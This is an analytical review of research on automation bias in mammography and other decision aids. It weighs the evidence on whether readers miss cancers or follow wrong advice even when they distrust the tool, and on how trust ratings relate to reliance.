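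The results for the cancers that were probably invisible also suggest that aided readers were less willing to recall women than unaided readers were. In two of these cases, none of the 20 aided readers recalled the woman, but six of the 19 unaided readers did in one case and four did in the other. If the cancers really were invisible, the unaided readers must have recalled these women because of something else on the films.

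Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, examined the paper forms on which the trial's readers had marked each suspicious feature. About 13.5% of the readers' recalls of women with cancer were based on a feature that was not the cancer. This happened equally often with and without the tool.

The same forms provide better evidence that the tool affects what readers notice. Each reader in the trial had judged the same films with and without the tool, so a difference between two groups of people cannot explain the results. When the tool left a cancerous feature unmarked, readers were less likely to detect it with the tool than without. When the tool marked a cancerous feature, they were more likely to detect it and to consider it malignant.

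*Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues on the risks and benefits of such tools, describes similar effects found by other researchers. Zheng and colleagues showed seven radiologists the same mammograms without prompts and with four sets of prompts that had different rates of missed cancers and false prompts. When the prompting was less accurate, the radiologists missed more cancers in unprompted areas. Taplin and colleagues had 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms twice, and found that they were less likely to identify visible but unprompted cancers when using the tool.

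Together, these studies make it likely that the tool caused some of the extra misses in the 2004 experiment, but how many is uncertain. In the trial, where readers served as their own controls, the tool raised the miss rate by only about two percentage points on the cancers it had failed to mark. But only three to six of the trial's cancers had no prompts at all, and the 2004 readers differed most on those.

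The size of the 2004 effect also does not apply directly to ordinary screening. Half the women in the experiment had cancer, whereas very few women who attend screening do, and radiologists read films differently when they expect more disease. In a clinic, readers can also consult earlier mammograms and discuss a doubtful case with a colleague.

The tool's false prompts also differed from those in the trial. Alberdi and colleagues meant to keep them at the same level and state that 27% of the healthy women had no prompts, but their table gives 18 of 30, or 60%. The aided readers therefore saw a tool that produced far fewer false prompts than the one they remembered, which may have made its prompts, or their absence, more believable to them.

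### Stronger and weaker readers

The tool's average effect could be close to zero even if it helps with some cancers and hinders with others. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, looked for this pattern in the original trial. They scored each reader's ability as the share of cancers she recalled without the tool minus the share of healthy women she recalled. A perfect reader would score 1, and one who recalled women at random would score 0. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. The researchers measured the difficulty of a cancer as the share of readers who missed it without the tool.

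Povyakalo and colleagues then used logistic regression to estimate the probability that a reader of a given ability would recall a cancer of a given difficulty, with and without the tool. The difference between the two probabilities is the tool's estimated effect. The estimates suggested that the tool helped most readers but hindered the best ones, so they divided the readers at a score of 0.65 and checked the raw results.

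The 44 weaker readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers with the tool than without it (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). The six strongest readers recalled 40% of the 15 harder cancers without the tool and about 26% with it, a drop of 14.5 percentage points (3.4 to 25.7). This was below the 29% of harder cancers that the other readers recalled without the tool.

There are several reasons to be cautious about this surprising result. The researchers drew the dividing line after looking at the data. Six readers made only about 90 decisions on the harder cancers, so a fall of 14.5 points amounts to roughly 13 recalls. Taylor and colleagues had also looked for a difference between more and less able readers in the same trial and found no evidence of one.

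Regression to the mean is also a risk. People who score best in one session usually owe part of their success to luck, so they tend to do less well in another session whatever tool they use. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the six strongest readers by their scores without the tool, then compared those scores with their results with it. They argue that this mattered little because readers' ability scores were not significantly correlated with the share of cancers they recalled. Their argument is not fully convincing, since the share of cancers recalled is part of the ability score.

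The analysis of individual features is less open to this objection because it averaged readers' scores over both sessions. It also found that the tool hindered the most able readers, roughly the top 10 to 20%, though on features of moderate difficulty. The pattern may therefore be real, even if 14.5 points overstates it. Similarly, a study of spelling and grammar software by Galletta and colleagues, cited in the handbook chapter, found that errors the software failed to flag harmed the work of skilled writers more than that of less skilled ones.

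This result is only weak evidence against the view that misplaced trust causes the errors. The best readers have the most reason to trust their own eyes over the tool, so one might expect them to be the hardest to mislead, but nobody measured how much these readers trusted the tool or themselves. They would also have found more of the difficult cancers without the tool, so there were more cancers that the tool could cause them to miss. A reader who would have missed a cancer anyway cannot miss it because of the tool.

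It is also unclear whether the strongest readers were relying on the absence of prompts. The tool had correctly marked only four of the 15 harder cancers, which fits that explanation. But Povyakalo and colleagues found no significant effect on these readers for either the cancers the tool had marked correctly or those it had missed, when they analysed the two sets separately.

### Where the claim of mistrust comes from

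In 2009, Alberdi and colleagues wrote that the effects they had found "could not be attributed to complacency" and could coexist with "users' reported mistrust towards the tool". For this they cited only their 2004 paper, which contains no trust rating and does not report that any reader expressed mistrust.

However, the paper's comments on the readers' attitudes fit the view that automation bias depends on trust. Alberdi and colleagues wrote in 2004 that the aided readers had become familiar with the tool in the trial and "knew it was very sensitive". They suggested that readers' expectations of the tool might have affected how they approached the cancers it missed. The readers had used a tool that marked three-quarters of cancers, and nobody told them that it would now mark only a third, so they would have trusted it too much if their trust had not changed.

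In the 2004 paper, Alberdi and colleagues thought it likely that, in at least some cases, the absence of prompts had made readers complacent and less attentive. Alternatively, they suggested, a reader might notice something ambiguous, see that the tool had not marked it, and decide it was harmless. A year later they wrote that they had found no evidence of reduced attention. But the experiment could hardly have produced such evidence, because it recorded which women the readers recalled, not how carefully they searched the films.

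Only ten of the 20 readers completed the questionnaire after the experiment, which asked how the new cases and the tool's behaviour compared with those in the trial. Four of the ten thought the tool had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. Five found its prompts more useful than in the trial because fewer of them were distracting, although the tool had just missed two-thirds of the cancers. The ten readers who did not complete the questionnaire may have been less impressed.

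In the same 2009 paper, Alberdi and colleagues made a second claim that depends on the 2004 experiment. They wrote that uncertainty can lead people to rely on a tool more than they normally would, "even if they do not trust its reliability", and that they had found evidence of this in readers' decisions about hard-to-detect cancers. The experiment fits the part about uncertainty, since the aided readers did worst on hard-to-see cancers, but it provides no evidence about what readers do when they distrust the tool.

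### What readers said about the tool

Sociologists and computer scientists who observed readers at work found better evidence of mistrust. *‘Repairing’ the Machine* (Hartswood, Procter and colleagues, 2003) reports an ethnographic study done during the trial, and the 2005 paper summarises observations from both the trial and everyday screening. The observers spent about a month watching and filming readers, asked them to think aloud as they worked, and discussed difficult cases with them afterwards.

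Readers complained that the tool produced too many false prompts, that these were distracting, and that it failed to mark obvious features. Some prompts puzzled them. They often dismissed a prompt as an artefact or an obviously harmless feature, and sometimes the prompt was correct. In the trial as a whole, there were 279 occasions when readers using the tool missed a cancer it had correctly marked, compared with 314 misses of those cancers when they read the same films without it. Readers who believed every prompt would have missed far fewer of these cancers.

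But the readers also said that the tool drew their attention to subtle signs they might have overlooked, and that its consistency made up for human weaknesses. One reader, looking at dense breast tissue, said "without the prompt I'd probably let it go", and decided she would probably recall the woman. The observers also saw readers treat the absence of a prompt as evidence that a recall was unnecessary.

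These comments show that some readers doubted the tool and some relied on it. But the published accounts do not link readers' complaints to their decisions, so the comments do not establish that anyone relied on the tool despite mistrusting it. The readers who complained most may have paid the least attention to it. All 20 aided readers in the 2004 experiment had taken part in the trial, so some of them may have been among those observed, but nothing links what any of them said to the cancers they missed.

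Most of the complaints were also about false prompts, and a reader may distrust a tool's prompts but still be reassured when it gives none. The more readily the tool marks harmless features, the more reassuring an unmarked film becomes. Alberdi and colleagues themselves suggested in 2005 that readers learned more from the absence of prompts than from their presence.

The complaint that the tool failed to mark obvious features is more relevant, because it concerns the absence of prompts. A reader who had noticed such failures had a reason not to feel reassured by an unmarked film, but she may not have distrusted the tool for every kind of feature. The observers found that readers gradually formed expectations about what the tool would mark, and sometimes predicted a prompt before looking at the printout. Such a reader might ignore the lack of a prompt on a kind of feature she had seen the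 tool miss, and still rely on the tool for a kind she expected it to catch. If she then missed a cancer of the second kind, she would have made the error because she trusted the tool to mark cancers of that kind.

The City studies therefore do not contain a clear case of a reader who expected the tool to overlook cancers and still missed one because the tool had not marked it. The observations make it plausible that such readers exist. To show that they do, an experimenter would have to ask readers how far they trust an unmarked film, separately from how far they trust a prompt, and compare each reader's answers with her decisions. The causal diagram that Alberdi and colleagues published in 2009 includes several ways for an aid to cause omissions without being trusted, and it has to be judged on other evidence.

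## How an aid can cause errors in a person who does not trust it

In 2009, Alberdi and colleagues published a diagram of the ways software that prompts its users can make them miss more targets than they would alone. Trust is only one of about twenty factors in it. Arrows show which factors increase or reduce others, and when several arrows point to the same factor, any one of those causes may be enough to change it. So, according to the diagram, the software could cause a mammogram reader to miss a cancer even if she does not trust it.

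Alberdi and colleagues call the diagram incomplete and its main links conjectures, and they did not measure the strength of any link. To show that automation bias does not need trust, a mechanism must be able to work in someone who distrusts the aid. The error it produces must also be automation bias, not an error the aid caused in some other way, such as by wasting the person's time.

Every route in the diagram ends with the reader doing one of three things: searching the film less thoroughly, using the prompts to judge what a feature is as well as to find it, or requiring stronger signs of cancer before she recalls a woman.

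### Searching less when there is no prompt

A reader may search less because she has learned that films without prompts seldom contain cancer. The mix of cases in the original trial shows how informative a missing prompt was. *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) gives the range in the number of cases of each kind across the trial's three sets of 60 mammograms. The midpoints of those ranges describe a typical set only approximately, because they add up to 57 cases rather than 60.

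| Typical set in the trial | Cancers | Healthy women | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts somewhere on the film | 15.5 | 31.5 | 33% |
| No prompts | 1.5 | 8.5 | 15% |
| All cases | 17 | 40 | 30% |

A prompt somewhere on the film raised the chance of cancer only from 30% to 33%, but the absence of prompts halved it. A reader could therefore be right to dismiss most prompts and still be reassured when a film had none.

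Alberdi and colleagues call this "normative reliance" and distinguish it from trust, which they treat as a feeling that may be stronger or weaker than experience warrants. A reader who finds the tool irritating can still notice that its unmarked films are usually healthy. But she also expects it to catch most cancers, which is close to what Lee and See mean by trust. She can make this error with a low opinion of the tool as a whole, but only if she has some confidence that the films it leaves unmarked are healthy.

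Giving some weight to the absence of prompts is not a bias. In the typical set, about 9% of cancers and 21% of healthy women had no prompts, so a film without prompts was roughly 0.4 times as likely for a woman with cancer as for a healthy woman. If a reader sees an ambiguous feature and puts the chance of cancer at 40%, the lack of prompts should, by Bayes's rule, lower her estimate to a little over 20%. If she recalls women only when the chance is above 30%, she should not recall this woman, and sometimes she will be wrong. In their handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues accordingly describe training readers to ignore missing prompts altogether as simple but not optimal.

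Giving weight to a missing prompt becomes a bias when the reader relies on it instead of the film. About one in seven of the trial's unprompted cases was a cancer, so a missing prompt did not justify skipping the search. She may also give the missing prompt too much weight, because 0.4 is an average. The tool tended to miss the cancers that readers found hard to see, so for the faint features that leave her unsure, a missing prompt is weaker evidence than it is for obvious ones.

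In the 2004 experiment, the absence of prompts was a useful sign that a woman was healthy only if the paper's table is right. The table gives the share of healthy women with no prompts as 60%, but the text gives it as 27%. If the table is right, nine of the 27 unprompted cases were cancers, or 33%, compared with 50% in the whole set. If the text is right, only about eight healthy women had no prompts, so roughly nine of the 17 unprompted cases were cancers, and readers would have had no reason to find the absence of prompts reassuring.

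Eye-tracking can show whether readers do search less. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of ten British screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, in 2024 and 2025. The readers examined 60 mammograms unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and mammograms from 14 healthy women on which it had placed false prompts.

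The median reader's sensitivity on the 14 missed cancers fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI, or from about ten cancers to five or six. Readers' eyes also paused slightly less often on these films, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) quotes the researchers as attributing the undetected lesions to reduced search effort and fewer pauses.

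The eye movements are not strong evidence for that explanation. Readers' rate of fixations fell by only about 6%, while their detections fell by nearly half, so they may have looked at some of the cancers and dismissed them. Taib and colleagues also found that search changed only when the AI was wrong, which is odd because readers could not know when it was wrong. If the absence of marks makes readers search less, they should also search less on healthy films that the AI correctly leaves unmarked. The study included only six such films, so it could easily have missed a change. All ten readers also read the films unaided first, which makes it hard to separate the AI's effect from the effect of seeing the films again.

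Searching less is sometimes harmless. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers and colleagues tracked readers' eyes on 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. Readers distinguished cancers from healthy cases better on average with AI than without. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that the AI led readers to concentrate on suspicious areas. This saves effort when the AI has marked the right place, but the reader can miss a cancer that is somewhere else.

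### Using prompts as a diagnosis

The designers of the mammography tool meant its prompts to draw attention to a feature, not to indicate whether it was cancer. The product's label carried a warning against dismissing a suspicious finding because the device had failed to mark it. Alberdi and colleagues call it "explicit diagnostic misuse" when users give prompts more weight than the designers intended. Such misuse is not necessarily a mistake, because the presence or absence of a prompt has some diagnostic value.

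In the trial, false prompts made readers more likely to classify harmless features as cancer. According to the handbook chapter, this effect outweighed the help that correct prompts gave in classifying real cancers. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar effect among nine readers who examined brain scans with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked a harmless blood vessel, inexperienced readers rated 23% of scans unremarkable, compared with 63% without the AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% unremarkable both with and without it.

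A reader who changes her diagnosis because of a mark usually thinks the mark is informative, so this mechanism normally requires some trust. But the inexperienced readers may have lacked confidence in themselves more than they trusted the AI, and the ratings cannot distinguish low self-confidence from trust. Either way, the error is automation bias if the reader follows the mark instead of what she would have concluded from the scan.

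### Demanding stronger signs before acting

A reader who knows that prompts are coming may be less cautious on her first look. She sees a borderline feature and provisionally decides against a recall, expecting to reconsider if the tool marks it. If the tool marks nothing, the decision stands. She has followed the instructions, since she did not let a missing prompt change her mind, but she would have recalled the woman if she had been reading without the tool.

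The diagram also allows for readers changing their standards more deliberately. Prompts can lead readers to recall more women, but a screening programme can investigate only a limited number. To keep the total down, a reader may require stronger signs before recalling a woman when the aid gives no prompt. The reader may then miss some cancers she would have caught unaided, even if she catches more overall.

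Signal detection theory separates this kind of change from a loss of ability. It assumes that each film produces some level of suspicion in the reader, and that she recalls the woman if the level exceeds a threshold. In the simplest version, the levels for women with and without cancer form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The threshold, c, is measured from the midpoint between the centres, so a higher c means greater reluctance to recall. If z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, then:

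d′ = z(sensitivity) + z(specificity)

c = [z(specificity) − z(sensitivity)] / 2

The averages for the two groups in the 2004 experiment give these results:

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 52% | 68% |
| Specificity | 90% | 86% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.33 | 1.55 |
| Threshold (c) | 0.62 | 0.31 |

The aided readers had a threshold about twice as high as the unaided readers' and were somewhat worse at telling cancers from healthy cases. The higher threshold is consistent with a general reluctance to recall patients. The weaker discrimination would suggest that the aided readers also took in less from the films or made poorer use of what they saw.

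However, the difference in discrimination may not be real. Alberdi and colleagues report that the aided readers were right about 92% of healthy women with prompts and 94% of those without, so their overall specificity cannot be 90%. Combining these figures gives about 93%, and the same calculation for the unaided readers gives about 88%. Discrimination is then 1.54 with the tool and 1.62 without it, a much smaller difference. The threshold is still about twice as high with the tool (0.72 compared with 0.34).

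Both versions treat each group as a single reader, but averaging people with different thresholds makes discrimination look lower than it is for a typical member. The equal width of the curves is also an assumption. The calculation cannot show that the tool raised the threshold, because the readers were not randomly assigned to the groups.

Studies comparing reading with and without AI have found changes in the same direction. In the Swedish study *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support reduced sensitivity by 7%, increased specificity by 28% and cut reading time by 38%. Readers in the eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues also became less willing to recall healthy women whose films had false prompts. Their specificity on these films rose from 21% to 39%, although following the prompts should have lowered it.

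AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman's mammogram on which the AI placed three prompts, two with suspicion scores of 35% and one with a score of 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area for recall without the AI, but only two did so with it. Hall takes this as a sign that the readers were reasonably sceptical of what the AI flagged. They may instead have followed its scores, because a score of 10% or 35% may have reassured them that the area was probably harmless, so a reader who rejects a prompt does not necessarily distrust the AI.

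A reader who waits for the prompts to give her a second chance must have some confidence that the tool will mark a real cancer. If she then settles a question she had left open because there is no mark, and is wrong, the error is automation bias. A reader who raises her threshold to limit recalls doesn't need to trust the tool, since she might do so only because a manager complained about the recall rate. But she still judges the film itself, by a stricter standard, so the cancers she misses are not cases of automation bias.

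### Time lost to false prompts

Designers can make a tool catch more cancers by having it mark more features, but this usually produces more false prompts. In an early evaluation, the mammography tool averaged 2.06 prompts per case, or more than 120 in a set of 60 cases. A reader has to look at a prompt before dismissing it, and observers found that readers also wanted to explain why it was there. This leaves less time and attention for the rest of the film.

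This mechanism does not require trust. A distrustful reader may be more vulnerable, because she examines every prompt carefully. In Taib's study, according to AuntMinnie, median reading time was 34 seconds for films with four or more prompts and 25 seconds for films with none, but films with many prompts may have been harder to read. The experiment by Zheng and colleagues is better evidence because it varied the accuracy of the prompts on the same mammograms. Less accurate prompts led radiologists to miss more unprompted cancers.

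If a reader runs out of time because of the tool and misses a cancer, the tool has caused an error, but she has not used its output in place of the film. Alberdi and colleagues say that this route involves neither over-reliance nor complacency. This route therefore meets the first test but not the second.

False prompts can also discredit a correct one. If the tool marks several obviously harmless spots around a real cancer, the reader may conclude that the marks in that area are uninformative and dismiss the cancer too. Alberdi and colleagues compare this to crying wolf. This error requires distrust, and it is the opposite of automation bias because the reader wrongly rejects the tool's output. There is little evidence that this makes readers miss many cancers overall, since readers in the trial missed fewer correctly marked cancers with the tool than without it.

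### Shared responsibility and the lack of a better source

Alberdi and colleagues suggest that people may hand over responsibility to a tool just because it is there. They compare this to social loafing, people's tendency to put in less effort when working in a group. A reader who thinks the software is poor has no reason to expect it to find the cancer for her. She may still feel less responsible, because her hospital chose to install the software and missing a cancer looks more excusable if the computer missed it too.

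That would be a way to err without trust, but the evidence for it comes from groups of people, and a computer may not have the same effect. Whether the error is automation bias depends on how the person reading the film uses the tool's output. If she searches carelessly no matter what the tool marks, only its presence has affected her. If she stops searching because it has marked nothing, she has used the absence of marks in place of the film. An experiment could distinguish these cases by giving people the same tool but changing what it marks.

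A person may also rely on an aid she distrusts because she is uncertain. The diagram includes cases in which the reader is very unsure and has no more reliable source. She may then give the tool more weight than usual, much as a lost walker may follow a map she knows is out of date. She can do this without trusting the tool, as long as she thinks it is better than nothing.

The original trial provides some evidence of this. Readers could express doubt by choosing "discuss but probably recall" or "discuss but probably no recall". When they had been doubtful about a healthy woman without the tool, they tended to move towards a firm "no recall" decision when they used it. Alberdi and colleagues found no similar pattern for cancers. The absence of prompts may have settled readers' doubts about healthy women. But even without a tool, a second reading of a doubtful case will often end in the usual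 answer, and for healthy women the usual answer is "no recall".

Relying on a poor source for lack of a better one does not fit the definition of automation bias well, because the definition presupposes that other evidence was available. If the film is too ambiguous to read and the reader has nothing else to consult, the tool has not displaced better evidence. If she uses the tool when she could have looked at the patient's earlier mammograms or asked a colleague, the error does qualify. But in that case she had a better source, and she may have chosen the tool because it takes less effort.

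### Saving effort with an imperfect aid

According to Alberdi and colleagues, Wickens and Dixon doubt that complacency explains automation bias. They argue that operators know the aid is unreliable but choose to depend on it to save their attention for other tasks, especially when busy. Skitka and colleagues' description of an aid as a heuristic fits this account, since people use heuristics to avoid the work of a full search.

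If an operator's aid is wrong one time in ten and each check of its advice takes her 20 seconds, she spends an average of 200 seconds on checks to catch one mistake. She has to neglect another task during that time. If the mistake would do less harm than the neglect, she is better off skipping the checks. She can skip them and still think the aid is bad, and she might say so on a questionnaire.

When such an aid fails, her error is automation bias, because she used its advice in place of evidence she could have consulted. The effort account therefore comes closer than most of the diagram's mechanisms to passing both tests. She must still believe the aid is right often enough to be worth following, as a defender of the trust view can point out, but she is not overestimating it. If trust means only the belief that an aid is better than nothing, almost everyone who uses one trusts it, and telling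 users how reliable it is would not stop them from relying on it.

The account also has a limit, because the less accurate the aid is, the more errors the operator must accept to save time. If she believes it is no better than chance, following it has no advantage over guessing, though it may still be easier than thinking the decision through.

The first experiment by Manzey and colleagues suggests that people save effort when checking an aid. The students supervising a simulated spacecraft gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential for checking the aid's diagnosis, but they kept opening about 93.5% of the essential ones. Someone who blindly trusted the aid would have had little reason to be so selective.

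The experiment also compared three versions of the aid that gave the same diagnoses. One left the repair to the student, one recommended the steps, and one carried them out once the student had confirmed the diagnosis. To check the hardest faults, students had to intervene in the system and see how it responded. Students with the most automated version skipped more of these tests than the others did, although they accessed most of the readings they needed.

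Their perceived workload also fell the most when they had the aid, so overload was probably not why they skipped checks. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the students had become used to not intervening, because their version of the aid did all the repairs. This explanation does not require trust, but the students may also have trusted the aid more because it could do more. The researchers did not measure trust in this experiment.

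### Looking at the evidence without taking it in

People can also follow wrong advice after checking it. In the two experiments, more than half of the students who accepted a wrong diagnosis had done so. Manzey and colleagues attribute most of these errors to "looking-but-not-seeing". They compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in front of them because their attention is elsewhere.

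The researchers considered it unlikely that the students had misunderstood the readings or given them too little weight, because the students were well trained and the readings clearly contradicted the aid. In the second experiment, three students wrongly reported a normal nitrogen flow, which was what the aid's diagnosis implied. They may have seen what the aid had led them to expect. But the researchers questioned them only after they had accepted the diagnosis, so they may instead have read the figure correctly and remembered it wrongly.

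These errors are automation bias, because the students accepted the aid's diagnosis despite contrary evidence in front of them. They don't show that the bias occurs without trust, since students in the second experiment rated their trust in the aid fairly highly. A distrustful person should be better protected because she is looking for discrepancies, but this protection could wear off. If a hospital requires a clinician to check every output of a program she dislikes, and hundreds of checks in a row find no errors, she may go on opening the right screens without really reading them.

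If this happens, an experimenter who measures automation bias only by counting checks would conclude that the clinician was vigilant, and might wrongly attribute her error to a decision to trust the aid over the evidence.

### Anchoring on an answer

Most of these mechanisms require the person to think the aid has some value, or at least to have stopped paying attention. Anchoring, in which a person's judgement tends to move towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one, may require neither. *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) found that arbitrary numbers could influence people's estimates if they paid enough attention to the numbers. Warning people about the effect did not reliably prevent it, though those who knew more about the subject were less susceptible.

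An AI system that gives a tumour percentage or a suspicion score supplies a number that can act as an anchor. A doctor who considers the score worthless might still make an estimate closer to it than if she had never seen it. She could make this error without trusting the system, and a lower opinion of it would not necessarily protect her. But anchoring fits the definition of automation bias only loosely, because the score may influence her even if she considers all the other evidence. It is a clear case of automation bias only if the score moves her away from a conclusion that the evidence supported.

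Anchoring is hard to isolate as the cause of an error when people have some reason to believe the system advising them. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues in which radiologists began some readings without AI. After seeing a wrong AI recommendation, they revised a correct first impression towards it in 61 of 180 cases (34%). The article calls this "anchoring-related revision bias", but the radiologists may have thought that the AI was more likely to be right.

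When the AI's recommendation came first, the radiologists followed it in 36% of cases. If they had been anchoring on it, the effect should have been clearly stronger when they saw it before forming their own view. Adding explanations to the recommendations roughly halved both rates, which also suggests that the radiologists were considering whether to believe them. A better test of anchoring would use advice that participants know to be useless.

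Even if anchoring does occur without trust, it cannot easily explain why a reader misses a cancer that the aid did not mark. Anchoring shifts a reader's judgment towards a suggested score or diagnosis, and an unmarked film provides neither. For the missing mark to influence her, she has to take it as a sign that the film is clear, or at least as a reason to stop looking.

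## Whether trust ratings predict reliance, and what stated distrust shows

If inattention or a wish to save effort can make people follow an aid they do not trust, their trust ratings should be a poor guide to how often they follow it. Researchers have found that this is true on average, but it could also be because the ratings do not measure the trust that guides behaviour.

### Correlations across people

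Patton and Wickens (2024, *The relationship of trust and dependence*) reviewed studies that measured both trust and dependence, their word for reliance of every kind. The average correlation between the two across people was quite low, so people who trusted an aid more did not necessarily rely on it more.

Patton's 2023 dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, contains an earlier version of the review. She found 14 articles on experiments in which participants rated their trust on a questionnaire and the experimenters separately recorded what they did. The mean correlation between rated trust and reliance was 0.15, with a standard deviation of 0.27, and individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. Squaring 0.15 gives about 0.02, so differences in rated trust accounted for only about 2% of the variation in reliance.

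Patton lists 25 correlations behind this average, and a few more for how often people looked at the automation. Sorted by the behaviour she assigns to each, their simple averages are:

| Behaviour compared with trust ratings | Correlations | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting on the aid's alerts | 10 | 0.13 | −0.22 to 0.45 |
| Taking no action when the aid is silent | 9 | 0.21 | 0.11 to 0.47 |
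| Switching the automation on | 6 | 0.07 | −0.23 to 0.71 |
| Looking at the automation | 3 | −0.31 | −0.41 to −0.25 |

These averages are rough. The same participants often supply several correlations, and some samples are tiny (the 0.71 comes from six people). Five correlations from Chien and colleagues make up about half of the total sample, and without them the sample-weighted average falls to about 0.10. Selective reporting may also have affected the figures. Patton notes that one paper reported the size of its significant correlation between trust and following the aid's silence, but not the size of its non-significant correlation between trust and following alerts.

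Even so, all nine correlations for silence are positive, while some of those for alerts are positive and some are negative. Trust may therefore matter a little more for the behaviour that leads to omission errors.

These figures correlate trust with dependence, which includes following an aid when it is right, so they don't show whether trust correlates with error. Someone may follow an aid often and still catch its mistakes. The review therefore tests only the step from trust to reliance in the trust view's causal chain, and it finds a weak link in the predicted direction. This counts against the view that trust and reliance are nearly the same thing, but it is consistent with trust being one influence among several.

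Some studies that report a stronger link do not measure behaviour. For example, *Psychological determinants of trust and reliance on automated decision-support systems* (2026) found strong support for a model in which trust shapes people's intention to rely on a system. But trust and intention were both measured by questionnaire, and people who answer one question favourably may also answer the next one favourably.

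### What happens when the aid gets better or worse

Patton and Wickens also examined experiments that changed the aid's reliability. As reliability increased, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence did. Since both rose, the low correlation across people does not mean trust and reliance are unrelated. Patton also cites three studies in which trust statistically accounted for some of reliability's effect on dependence.

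The difference in speed could explain some cases of stated distrust. If ratings respond more than behaviour does, people who use a worse aid will think much less of it but follow it only somewhat less. They could sincerely call it poor and still use it a good deal. This may be sensible, since an aid that is right 70% of the time can still be better than an unaided person. The figure of "twice" is only a rough guide, because it depends on how one compares a step on a rating scale with a change in how often people follow advice.

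Behaviour can also change when ratings do not. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, gave participants an aid for identifying colours. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% during the task for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. The groups' trust did not differ at any stage, but their dependence rose and fell with the aid's reliability. Participants had evidently picked up something about the aid's performance that their ratings did not show.

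In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) found that trust ratings from 17 US Army aviators did not predict how long they left the automation on, how often they chose to use it or whether they accepted prompts to use it. The aviators rated their trust in automation generally before four five-minute trials, and their trust in this automation after each one. In each trial, they had to track a target, manage resources, monitor a system and handle communications, all at once. They could hand any of these tasks to the automation whenever they liked, and they sometimes saw a prompt to do so when their performance slipped.

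Task demands predicted reliance better than trust ratings did. The aviators chose to hand over resource management on 59 of 68 possible occasions and tracking on 51, compared with 25 for communications and 24 for system monitoring. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when they reported a higher workload. These results are consistent with the view that people rely on automation to save effort or attention, regardless of how much they trust it.

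However, 17 people are too few to rule out a moderate link, because a simple correlation across a sample of that size has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. The automation's reliability (70% or 90%) also made no significant difference to how much the aviators used it, so five minutes may have been too short for them to tell the better version from the worse one. Switching automation on also does not amount to overreliance. The aviators scored higher when they used it more, and the researchers did not measure whether they noticed its mistakes.

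### Trust and where people look

Eye movements are more direct evidence on whether trust makes people check less. In *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023) combined three experiments that had recorded how often people looked at an automated monitoring task. They distinguished three kinds of trust, based on what the automation achieves (performance), how it works (process) and why its designers made it (purpose). People with more performance-based trust looked at the automation less often, but trust based on process or purpose was not linked to how often they looked.

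This supports the trust view and suggests that a questionnaire could miss the link by measuring the wrong kind of trust. But three experiments from one group of collaborators are limited evidence for either conclusion. The average of −0.31 in Patton's review is in the same direction, but it comes from only two studies, with 35 and 6 participants.

Patton left another study, by Pak and colleagues, out of that average. Its participants had to ask for additional information before accepting or rejecting the aid's suggestion, and the more trusting ones asked more often (a correlation of 0.35). Patton excluded it because clicking for information and making sense of it takes much more effort than glancing at a display. That is reasonable, but clicking for information is closer to what the Berlin experimenters counted as checking a diagnosis. If trust reduces glances but not deliberate checks, it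 explains less of automation bias than the NASA-funded result suggests.

A higher workload can also make people look at an automated task less without increasing their trust in the automation. Patton describes an experiment by Zhang and Yang in which participants spent less time looking at the automated task as their other work increased, although their trust stayed the same. In another, by Karpinsky and colleagues, a higher workload led participants to look at the automated task less and to say they trusted the automation less. The results do not show that the participants who looked less made more errors.

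### Trust just before a decision

Most of these studies compare people's overall ratings with their behaviour over a whole session. In a preliminary study for *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) instead compared each decision with the trust the person had reported just before it. They then tested ways for an AI to respond to a user's trust.

Two groups of 30 people with university degrees answered school science questions, and 20 doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave their own answer, saw an AI's answer with a confidence score, and then gave a final answer. They learned which answer was correct and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers simulated the AI to control its accuracy, which was 71% for the doctors and one science group and 64% for the other science group.

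Srinivasan and Thomason looked only at cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. They calculated how often people switched to the AI's answer at each level of their latest trust rating. The correlation between trust and switching was 0.80 to 0.95, depending on the group. Trust had a correlation of 0.50 to 0.78 with overreliance, the share of wrong AI answers that people switched to, and of −0.90 to −0.74 with under-reliance, the share of correct AI answers that they refused. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

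This is better evidence for the trust view than an overall correlation, since the ratings came before the decisions and the outcome includes following wrong advice. But the coefficients make the link look stronger than it is, because they describe average rates at each level of trust, and averaging removes most of the variation between individual decisions.

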